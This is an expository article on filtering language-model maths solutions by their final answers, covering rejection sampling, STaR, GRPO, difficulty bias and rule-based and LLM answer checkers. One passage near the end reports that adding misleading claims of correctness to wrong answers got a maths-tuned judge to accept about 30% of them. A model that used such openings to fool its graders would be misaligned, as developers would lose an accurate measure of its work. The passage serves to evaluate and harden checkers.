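# Filtering model-written maths solutions by their final answers, and using LLM judges where no answer key exists

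## What it means to filter solutions by their final answers

Answer filtering selects among solutions that a language model has written to maths problems. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with an answer that the developer already takes to be right. It keeps the solution if the two match and discards it otherwise, without checking the steps in between. Developers use the method on a large scale because they train language models to reason partly on solutions written by other models, or by earlier versions of the same model, and they need some way to choose among them.

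A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a maths problem, current models write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and the chain of thought together with the final answer is a *trace*. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses the word this way, counting the final answer as the last step. The *answer key*, or key, is the reference answer to the problem. Developers usually tell the model where to put its answer so that a program can find it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a reasoning model, gives the example of putting the final answer in a box.

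### Why models write the solutions

Older training sets consist of worked solutions written by people, which tend to be short. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the average length of solutions across datasets. Human solutions average about 52 words in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and about 90 in MATH, which draws on school competitions. Model-written traces average more than 3,900 words in OpenThoughts-114K, a popular dataset, and about 11,100 in the paper's own dataset. These traces include the false starts, revisions and re-checking that people leave out of written solutions, and developers want their models to learn those habits too.

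Zhu and colleagues describe human annotation of solutions as slow, expensive and often unreliable for problems as hard as those frontier models now work on, since few people can solve them. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model trained to copy human solutions takes on human biases and is unlikely to find better methods. This is a reason to let models look for their own solutions, but Zhu and colleagues also warn that careless generation lets errors accumulate in the data. The model's output therefore has to be checked before the next round of training.

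### Checking answers and checking steps

The easiest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with the known one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, graded solutions to MATH problems this way without human help, because every problem in the dataset has an answer that a program can check. They had no such program for the individual steps, so they relied on human labellers, who produced 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. Uesato and colleagues had the same difficulty with much easier problems. They asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution, then discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with others or because the problem was ambiguous.

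Human grading takes longer as the mathematics gets harder. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, which contained 1,860 steps in total. That is at least two and a half hours per solution, including review rounds. Training runs need far more than 200 verdicts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Most of those questions were surely quicker to grade than an olympiad proof. But even at one minute per attempt, human graders would need almost 90,000 hours, whereas a program can compare two short answers in a fraction of a second.

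From the comparison of answers comes the *outcome reward*, a training signal that depends on the final answer alone:

R = 1 if the extracted answer equals the key, and R = 0 otherwise.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the reward in this form, and training then tries to maximise the average of R over all problems and attempts. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, give the defining property of this reward, which is that it depends on the answer and not on the reasoning before it. Developers vary the details. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer instead of 1. *VeriEvol* (2026), which concerns maths problems with images, subtracts a penalty when the model formats its response wrongly. Neither change makes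 the reward depend on the quality of the reasoning.

A *process reward* does depend on the quality of the steps. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model on those labels to estimate the probability that a step is correct. If the estimates for a solution of n steps are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the solution's score is their product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which represents the probability that every step is correct. One bad step is enough to make the score low, and so is a long run of slightly doubtful ones. For example, ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60. The method replaces most of the human grading with a model's estimates, but these can be no better than the human labels and the training behind them.

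Developers use the outcome check in two ways. The first is to select data for *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate finished traces by raising the probability it gives to each token. Developers have a model write several traces for each problem and keep only those that pass the check, a procedure known as *rejection sampling*. The second is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model being trained attempts the problems itself, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR and used a "verification function" in place of a reward model, a neural network that estimates how good a response is.

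In *VeriEvol*, an SFT example contains the trace for the model to copy, while the corresponding RLVR example omits the trace and holds the answer and a specification of how to check it, because the model has to produce the reasoning itself. When Zhu and colleagues find no correct trace for a problem, they can't use it for imitation, but they can still keep it for reinforcement learning, which needs only the answer.

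Many training pipelines use answer checking both to reward a model's attempts and to select data for fine-tuning. DeepSeek gave its model's attempts rewards of 1 or 0, and at a later stage sampled several responses per problem and kept only the correct ones, which according to *DeepSeek-R1* left about 600,000 reasoning traces for fine-tuning. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) takes the attempts that a larger "teacher" model makes during reinforcement learning and reuses them as SFT data for a "student", so the same answer-checking program can determine both the teacher's rewards and which attempts the student learns to copy.

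### One problem, four traces

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling screen with a school algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The answer in the key is 14. The table gives four invented traces for this problem and the reward each would earn from a program that compares answers character by character.

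| Trace | Steps | Final answer | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7. So 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, and x = 14. | 14 | 1 |
| Two cancelling errors | Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x + 7. So 5x = 2(3x + 7) = 6x + 14, and x = 14. | 14 | 1 |
| Late slip | Write the fraction as 2k/5k. Then 5k = 3 × 2k − 7 = 6k − 7, so k = 7. The numerator is 2 × 7 = 12. | 12 | 0 |
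| Unexpected form | Call the numerator x. Then 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14, and x is fourteen. | fourteen | 0 |

A *sound trace* is one whose steps are valid and sufficient to establish its answer. The first trace in the table is sound, and its answer is correct, since 3 × 14 − 7 = 35 and 14/35 = 2/5. The filter correctly keeps this trace.

The trace with two cancelling errors earns the same reward. It adds 7 where the problem subtracts 7, which leads to 5x = 6x + 14. The solution should then be x = −14, but the trace drops the minus sign and gets 14, the correct answer. With the denominator that this trace assumes, a numerator of 14 would give 14/49, or 2/7, not 2/5. A trace like this, with a correct final answer and flawed reasoning, is a *false positive*. The program compares the answers properly, but it doesn't check how the trace reached 14. Uesato and colleagues point out that,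 as a result, developers can easily remove bad reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, but have much more difficulty when it ends in a right one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, divide false positives into jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors, which include misreading the problem. The example above combines a conceptual error (the denominator) with a calculation error (the sign). A trace that reads only "The numerator is 14" would be an extreme jump in reasoning, and it would also earn the full reward.

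How serious a flaw must be to count is a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the final answer. Pandit and colleagues were stricter and had their experts mark every step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong. By that standard, the equation 5x = 2(3x + 7) is also wrong, although it follows correctly from the wrong denominator. Estimates of how common false positives are therefore depend partly on who graded the solutions and what instructions they were given.

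The filter correctly discards the trace with the late slip, because its answer is wrong. But this also discards useful work. The trace takes a neat route to the solution and every step is correct until the final multiplication, yet it gets the same zero as a page of nonsense. Step labels would record the difference by marking every step correct except the last. The product score that Lightman and colleagues use would also be low here, so a process reward may still penalise the slip, but it shows where the slip occurred.

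The trace that ends in "fourteen" is sound, but the filter discards it because the word does not match the digits "14". This is a *false rejection*, in which the checker marks a correct answer wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, describes answer matching as simple but brittle for this reason. The problem also arises with mathematical notation. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) used a symbolic algebra program to compare answers, so that equal expressions such as 1/√3 and √3/3 would match.

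The opposite error is a *false acceptance*, in which a checker passes a wrong answer. None of the four traces produces one, but an example is easy to construct. For GSM8K problems, *Tulu 3* extracts the last number in the model's response. Under such a rule, a trace that ends with "so the numerator is 12, not 14" would pass if the correct answer were 14.

Both terms also apply to a checker that grades whole solutions. If such a checker passes the trace with the two cancelling errors, that is a false acceptance, because the checker is meant to grade the reasoning and the reasoning is wrong. "False positive" describes the trace itself, regardless of any checker's verdict.

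### Problems without a usable key

Filtering by final answers requires an answer key, and nothing can serve as one for a proof. For example, one exam question that Lewkowycz and colleagues reproduce is to show that for two different numbers a and b, (a² + b²)/2 is greater than ((a + b)/2)². The question already contains the conclusion, so a good proof and a worthless one can end with the same line, and comparing that line with a reference would not tell them apart. Lewkowycz and colleagues left proof questions out of the undergraduate test set they compiled. DeepSeek also left proofs out of the maths problems for its reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reason that it is hard to determine whether they are correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) treats the inability to handle proofs as one of two basic limits of final-answer rewards. The other is that flawed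 logic or lucky errors can lead to a right answer.

When a model invents a new problem, it can also supply an answer, but nobody has confirmed that the answer is correct. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both the problems and the answers. GPT-5 and a second model, o4-mini, then each checked that the problem was well posed and the answer correct, and the researchers kept only problems that both models approved. Later training uses these answers as a key. However, the key rests only on agreement between two models, one of which also wrote the problems, so a misconception they share would end up in the key. For open questions, which nobody has solved, even a provisional key like this is unavailable.

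When a final answer can't simply be matched against a key, developers often use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that reads a solution and grades it. An *equivalence judge* compares an answer with the key and checks only whether the two mean the same. It would accept "fourteen" for "14", but it can't grade a problem that has no key. A *reference-free judge*, such as the proof grader that Shao and colleagues trained, needs no key but has to find the faults in the argument itself.

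## How sampled solutions become training data

An answer filter passes or fails one trace at a time. To build a training set, developers also have to decide which problems to use, how many traces to sample for each, and which correct traces to keep. Two teams with the same model, problems and answer key can therefore end up with quite different data.

### The basic procedure

Developers start from a set of problems with answer keys and have a model write k traces for each problem. The model picks its tokens partly at random, because otherwise all k traces would be identical. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The answer filter then discards the traces that don't match the key. In the experiments in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), for example, the model writes 16 traces per problem at a temperature of 0.7, a symbolic checker compares the answers with the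 key, and problems with no correct trace are removed.

An easy problem may leave a dozen correct traces that differ only in wording. Many developers therefore remove near-duplicates or cap the number of traces per problem, and a cap needs a rule for choosing among correct traces. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models on questions about weather, keeps at most two traces per question. It prefers traces with fewer errors in the code the model ran, then those with fewer turns, then shorter ones. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), which studies grid puzzles, keeps only the shortest correct trace for each input from the training tasks. Such rules affect the style the model learns, because the answer check doesn't distinguish concise traces from rambling ones.

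The developers then fine-tune a model on the remaining traces, including the reasoning, which affects accuracy a good deal. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly.

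Some developers stop after one round. Others have the fine-tuned model write new traces and repeat the procedure, hoping it will now solve problems it failed before.

### From verifiers to self-training

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the GSM8K problems, had already sampled and checked traces on a large scale, but used them to train a verifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They fine-tuned a model on human solutions, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier on both the correct and the wrong solutions. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to a problem and the verifier picked one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

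Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions labelled "correct" were false positives, so the verifier learned from those too. Accuracy fell once the 6B verifier ranked more than about 400 solutions per problem, which they attribute to the growing risk that a wrong solution gets a high score.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, a 6B-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write one trace per problem. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the traces with correct answers and used the fine-tuned model to write the next set. In every round, they restarted fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

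This loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because it learns nothing from those it fails. Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization. When the model fails a problem, they show it the correct answer and ask for a justification. For the fraction problem in the previous section, the prompt would include the numerator, 14, and the model would write steps that lead to it. If the new trace ends in 14, it enters the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

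The hints made little difference on GSM8K. GPT-J solved 3.1% of the test problems before training, 10.1% after STaR without hints and 10.7% after STaR with them. The hints contributed traces for only 0.5% of the training problems. They helped more with adding long numbers, where the model had almost no correct traces to start from. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round.

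Rationalization, in which the model is given the correct answer and asked to write a solution, can produce steps that only appear to lead to that answer. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried it in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*. They found that it substantially increased the number of false positives, which are solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, and left it out of their method.

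The alternative is to make more attempts at each problem. Zelikman and colleagues had little success with this. Sampling at higher temperatures produced more solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and models trained on the results did worse. But their model, GPT-J, was weak, and a large share of its correct answers may have been lucky. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues used stronger models and drew 100 traces per GSM8K problem at a temperature of 0.7, a method they called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, or RFT. Besides comparing answers, they used a program to check the arithmetic in each trace, which catches calculation errors but not a wrong choice of calculation.

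They then removed duplicates by listing the equations in each trace and keeping one trace per distinct list. The same equations in a different order counted as a different list. The Llama 7B model wrote an average of 53.3 correct traces per problem, of which 5.25 were distinct. Fine-tuning on the distinct traces together with the human solutions raised its accuracy to 41.7%, from 35.9% with the human solutions alone. Keeping the duplicates gave similar accuracy but made training take much longer.

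The number of distinct traces seems to matter more than the number of correct ones. The 33B model wrote 88.7 correct traces per problem, but only 2.78 of them were distinct, and RFT did not improve the model. Yuan and colleagues got better results by pooling traces from several models, which brought the 7B model to 49.3% accuracy.

Singh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the method over several rounds to the harder MATH problems and called it ReST-EM. They drew 32 traces per problem, kept at most 10 correct ones and, like Zelikman and colleagues, fine-tuned the original model in every round. PaLM 2-L, the larger of their models, reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many traces. The gain from extra rounds was small, and on programming problems a second round made the results worse, which they attribute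 to overfitting on a smaller set of problems.

### The DeepSeek-R1 pipeline

By 2025 rejection sampling had become one stage in a longer process. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, which produced a model that reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of prompts, sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote the traces in a more natural style. DeepSeek therefore checked the answers before the text was rewritten, although *DeepSeek-R1* also describes human checks of the rewritten data.

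DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on this small set, trained it further with reinforcement learning and then used it to write the roughly 600,000 reasoning traces mentioned in the previous section. Of these, 395,285 are for maths problems and average about 6,100 tokens, 211,129 are for programming, and the others are for science and logic. The rest of the dataset consists of about 178,000 general examples, such as writing tasks. At this stage DeepSeek also included problems that a simple rule could not check, and for some of them DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's output with the reference answer.

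DeepSeek removed even traces with correct answers if they contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was sometimes chaotic. These filters make the data easier to read, but they don't test whether the reasoning is valid. They would keep a tidy trace that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, and remove a sound one that switches into Chinese halfway through. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, DeepSeek ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

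According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, Alibaba also followed this recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and Xiaomi followed it for MiMo 7B.

### Why imitating correct traces is a form of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek used rejection sampling and reinforcement learning as separate stages, but the two are closely related mathematically. Let π(y) be the probability that a model writes trace y for a given problem, and let R(y) be the outcome reward, 1 or 0. The model's chance of solving the problem is the sum over all possible traces:

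J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Training should change the model's parameters in the direction in which J rises fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), this gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over traces that the model itself writes. Developers can't sum over all possible traces, but they can estimate the average from k samples:

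∇J ≈ (1/k) × [R(y₁) ∇log π(y₁) + … + R(yₖ) ∇log π(yₖ)]

This is the *policy gradient* in its simplest form. Every wrong trace has R = 0, which leaves the sum of ∇log π(y) over the correct traces. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those traces raises log π(y), so it moves the model in the same direction. If m of the k traces are correct, SFT usually divides by m instead of k, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. Zelikman and colleagues gave this derivation for STaR, with the answer filter as the reward.

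The equivalence is exact only for the first update after sampling, because later updates average over traces from an older version of the model. STaR and ReST-EM both make many updates on each set of traces. Singh and colleagues regard this as the main difference between ReST-EM and standard reinforcement learning, and accept it because constant resampling takes a lot of compute for large models. Fresh samples seem to help. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), RFT with traces from the current model clearly outperformed RFT with traces from the starting model. Caps and the removal of duplicates also break the equivalence, because they reduce the weight of problems with many correct traces.

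### What wrong answers add

Rejection sampling learns nothing from a wrong trace except that it should not be in the dataset. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, does use wrong traces. It replaces the reward with an *advantage*, which compares each trace with the others for the same problem:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₖ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₖ)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. The update then weights each trace's ∇log π(yᵢ) by Aᵢ. The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference model.

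DeepSeek's training used groups of 16 traces. If 8 traces in a group are correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct trace gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9 and the 15 wrong ones get about −0.26 each, so a correct trace counts for more when correct traces are rare in its group. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the group contributes nothing to training because every trace has the same reward.

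A negative advantage makes every token in a trace less likely. Of the four traces in the previous section, the one with the late slip would lose probability even on its correct early steps, and the one with two cancelling errors would gain as much as the sound trace. Training on traces with wrong answers doesn't make the reward more sensitive to reasoning.

Penalising wrong traces also makes training less stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why dropping them avoids the problem. Training can keep lowering the log-probability of a wrong trace without limit until the model breaks, whereas the log-probability of a correct trace can rise only to zero, when the model is certain to write it.

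*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much wrong answers help in training. It compared GRPO with RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which repeatedly samples, filters and fine-tunes in small batches. In each iteration the model wrote four traces for each of 1,024 problems. The RAFT++ variant corrects for the age of the samples and limits the size of updates, as GRPO does. Reinforce is a plain policy gradient with a reward of +1 or −1. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three sets of maths problems.

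| Method | Traces used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Correct and wrong | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Correct and wrong, relative to the group | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | As Reinforce, without all-correct and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

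GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Differences this small may well be noise. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the same RFT recipe reached 60.1% on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another. Still, the comparison shows that training on correct traces alone can nearly match GRPO, at least for models of this size.

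The two methods differed more in their progress during training than in their final results. RAFT++ improved faster at first, slowed down after about 100 iterations, and then fell behind GRPO. Xiong and colleagues found that its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, had dropped quickly. A model trained only on its own successes comes to repeat the same few traces and becomes less likely to find a new one. Cobbe and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained for too long on human solutions. The share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked early in training and then fell, while the share solved with a single attempt kept rising. The negative advantages in GRPO seem to slow this loss of variety.

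Wrong answers did not help when every trace for a problem was wrong. In that case, Reinforce with a reward of −1 makes all the traces less likely and has no correct trace to make more likely. Removing these problems improved Reinforce more than any other single change Xiong and colleagues tried, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. GRPO ignores these problems because all their advantages are zero, and rejection sampling ignores them because it keeps only correct traces. Much of GRPO's benefit over plain Reinforce therefore comes from dropping these problems, which filtering by final answer already does.

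### The bias towards easy problems

Both methods underrepresent problems that the model rarely solves. Suppose a model writes 16 traces for each of two problems, solving one 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time. The easier problem would yield an average of 16 × 0.5 = 8 kept traces, and the harder one 16 × 0.02 = 0.32. The chance that the harder problem yields any kept trace is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. If the original collection contained equal numbers of the two kinds, about 96% of the kept traces would come from the easier kind, and about 72% of the harder problems would have none.

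Capping the number of traces per problem helps only a little. With the 32 samples and limit of 10 that Singh and colleagues used, the easier problem would almost always reach the limit, and the harder one would yield 0.64 traces on average. The ratio falls to about 16 to 1, but more than half of the problems as hard as the second would still have no trace.

GRPO also reduces the imbalance, by giving rare successes a larger advantage. If a share p of the k traces is correct, the positive advantages add up to k√(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16, this sum is about 3.9 with one success and 8 when half the traces succeed. Rejection sampling without a cap gives weights of 1 and 8. But the model still learns nothing about the harder problem from the 72% of groups without a success.

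In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias in part of MetaMathQA, a popular dataset whose makers applied rejection sampling to the MATH training problems. People had graded those problems for difficulty from 1 to 5, and level 5 was the largest group. Yet the dataset had no new trace for 51.1% of the level 5 problems, and level 5 accounted for only 10.5% of all traces.

The missing problems may have been solvable with more attempts. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model specially trained in maths, solved over 90% of 500 MATH test problems at least once when it had more than 100 attempts at each. They therefore let the number of attempts depend on the problem. Their *Uniform* strategy samples each problem until it has 40 correct traces. *Prop2Diff* sets each problem's target in proportion to its difficulty, which they measure as the share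 of attempts that fail, and the hardest problems get 192 traces. In the example above, the 2% problem would have a target of about 188 traces and the 50% problem a target of 96, so the harder problem would now get about twice as many.

Tong and colleagues compared these strategies with ordinary rejection sampling. In each case, they used the same model to write the traces and trained on about 590,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six sets of test problems.

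| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary sampling | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points, and the two stronger ones about 1 point or less. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, so that new problems would help more than new solutions. On GSM8K, where most problems are easy, Prop2Diff did slightly worse than ordinary sampling for all four models. It also needs to keep at least one trace for every easy problem. Without that rule, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 8 points when the dataset was small.

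Although the datasets were equal in size, they took different amounts of computing to produce. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time needs about 2,000 attempts to yield 40 correct traces, compared with 80 for one that it solves half the time. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million traces in total, which took the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. They point out that this only has to be done once, since anyone can reuse the finished data. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also varies the number of samples, but adjusts it during training, and reports that this improves both RAFT and GRPO.

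More recent work favours the hardest problems for SFT but removes them for reinforcement learning. In *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), the best of several ways to select problems for SFT was to favour those that the model Qwen3-8B had failed in all four attempts. Before reinforcement learning, *VeriEvol* drops problems that the model always or never solves, and *JudgeRLVR* (2026) filters out both kinds during training. The difference lies mostly in who writes the traces. For SFT, a stronger model can supply a solution that the student would not have found. In reinforcement learning, the student has to find a solution itself, and if it never does, it has nothing to reinforce. *VeriEvol* adds that a problem the model never solves may be faulty, for example because its answer key is wrong.

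Extra sampling on hard problems can also add more false positives to the training set, meaning traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Counting correct answers does not reveal them. Suppose a model produces such traces in 1% of its attempts on both of the problems above. False positives would then make up one in 50 of the traces with correct answers for the problem it solves half the time, but half of those for the problem it solves 2% of the time. With 40 correct-answer traces for each problem, the training set would contain about one false positive for the easier problem and 20 for the harder one. The 1% is an assumption, as Tong and colleagues did not measure the real figure.

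## How an answer is compared with the key

A correct answer only earns a reward if the checker recognises it. Recognising a whole number is easy, but there are many correct ways to write a fraction, a set or a formula. Most checkers therefore find the final answer in the text, rewrite it in a standard notation and test whether it equals the key. Some developers then use a language model to judge whether the answers that fail this test are equivalent to the key.

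### Finding and parsing the answer

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a popular free program for checking answers. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify*, a short description of the project, the program extracts the answer by trying text patterns in order of priority, converts it into an expression in SymPy, a computer algebra library, and compares the result with the key.

Extraction fails when a model ignores the expected format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is just a letter. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, pattern matching failed on 47.4% of the responses from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and 6.0% of those from the 70B version. A low score for the smaller model would partly reflect its formatting.

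The program also has to parse the key, which can introduce errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, warns that parsing a key directly can alter the expression and that Math-Verify may misjudge unusual formats and problems with several answers. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, a later version of Math-Verify improved the handling of boxed answers that contain units, percentages or more than one value.

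Such details can change a model's score considerably. In Hugging Face's comparison of three checkers, two older programs gave scores of 8.0% and 12.9%, and Math-Verify gave 13.3%. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because the maths evaluation had been broken.

### Testing whether two answers are equal

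*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines why a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected some correct answers. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. The second, third and fourth rows of the table come from the paper's examples, and the other two are invented.

| Key | Model's answer | Difficulty for a program |
|---|---|---|
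| 1/2 | 0.5 | The characters differ |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 | One uses a power and the other a radical |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | One is an interval and the other an inequality |
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | The order differs |
| π/4 + kπ | 5π/4 + nπ | The letters and the starting points differ |

If the key is 1/2, a program that compares characters rejects 0.5, while one that calculates both values accepts it. Numerical comparison needs a tolerance because computers round decimals. The DART-Math checker, documented in hkust-nlp's *(Math) Evalution*, allows a relative difference of one part in a billion by default, which is too strict to accept 85.71 when the key is 600/7 (85.714285…). Xu and colleagues treat this pair as equivalent, which is debatable if the problem asks for an exact value. A tolerance of one part in a thousand would accept 85.71, but also 1,001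 in a counting problem whose answer is 1,000.

A computer algebra program can compare 1/∛4 with 2^(−2/3) by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. The difference is zero because ∛4 = 2^(2/3), but the program has to parse both expressions correctly and find the simplification.

A checker can't compare an interval with an inequality by subtracting one from the other, so it needs a separate rule to convert one into the other. It may also need the problem statement to interpret the brackets, because (1, 2) can mean an open interval or a point in the plane. For a list of pairs, the checker should ignore the order of the pairs but not the order within each pair, since (6, 3) and (3, 6) are different solutions.

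The last row gives two correct ways to write all solutions of tan x = 1. Subtracting the key from the answer leaves (n − k + 1)π, which is not zero for every n and k. Renaming n to k still leaves a difference of π. The program would have to recognise that both letters stand for any integer, so the two formulas produce the same set of numbers.

These difficulties grow when the answer is a larger mathematical object. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrincipiaBench, a test made of problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. In one case, SymPy failed to match the model's answer with the key, although both gave the same generating function, an infinite product. The two answers used different letters for the index and wrote its range differently, and the key began with the words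 "The generating function is". SymPy also failed to match −4ni with −4in, where the two answers used different typesetting commands for the imaginary unit i.

### What an equivalence judge sees

A language model can handle many of these variations without a separate rule for each. In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose using an LLM judge to avoid the rigidity of symbolic comparison. Developers still have to define which answers count as equivalent. Under the judge prompt in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), an answer matches the key if a competent mathematician would accept it as having the same mathematical content. The order or representation can differ, but the answer can't omit a solution or add one. The judge only receives answers that a SymPy check has rejected.

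In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give their judges the key and the extracted answer, and some prompts also include the problem. The problem matters when the key is π/4 and the answer is 45°, because the judge needs to know that both refer to an angle. None of these prompts includes the trace, and Xu and colleagues also leave it out of the input to TinyV, their small judge.

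Hiding the trace from the judge saves compute, because a trace can run to thousands of tokens and a final answer is usually short. The extra text also distracts small judges. Huang and colleagues left even the problem out of their simplest prompt to reduce overthinking.

A trace also contains an argument for its answer, which might lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues tested something similar by adding misleading openings to wrong answers, such as a claim to know that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30.2% of these answers, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B accepted 1.9%.

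Hiding the trace also keeps the judge's task narrow. In the fraction problem, an equivalence judge should pass the trace with two cancelling errors because its answer, 14, matches the key. If the judge had access to the steps, it might fail the trace for those errors, and the developer would no longer know what the reward measured.

Because the judge receives only the extracted text, it cannot correct extraction errors or use any explanation in the trace of what a letter in the answer stands for.

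### How often checkers make mistakes

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on problems from four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the key, and two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, including some from a general science dataset. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The table shows each checker's *recall*, the percentage of correct answers it accepted, for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column is for the science dataset.

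| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

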